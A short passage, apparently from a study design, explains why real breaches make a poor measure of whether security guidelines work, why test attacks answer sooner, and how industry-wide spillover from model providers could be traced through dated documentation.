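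Real breaches would be a poor main measure of whether the guidelines work. If 4% of firms normally suffered a breach each year and the guidelines halved that, a study would need more than 2,000 firms to detect the difference reliably, and it would still miss any breach that nobody noticed. Test attacks give an answer sooner, though real attackers can adapt to a product's defences in ways the tests may miss.

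This study would also miss any influence that reaches all firms at once. If a model company followed the guidelines and made its default settings safer for every customer, both groups would benefit equally and comparing them would show no effect. To look for this influence, researchers could check dated documentation to see when each large provider introduced a particular measure. If a provider already offered versioned APIs in 2022, the 2023 guidelines can't be the reason. A later date would leave the question open, and the researchers would have to ask the people who made the decision.
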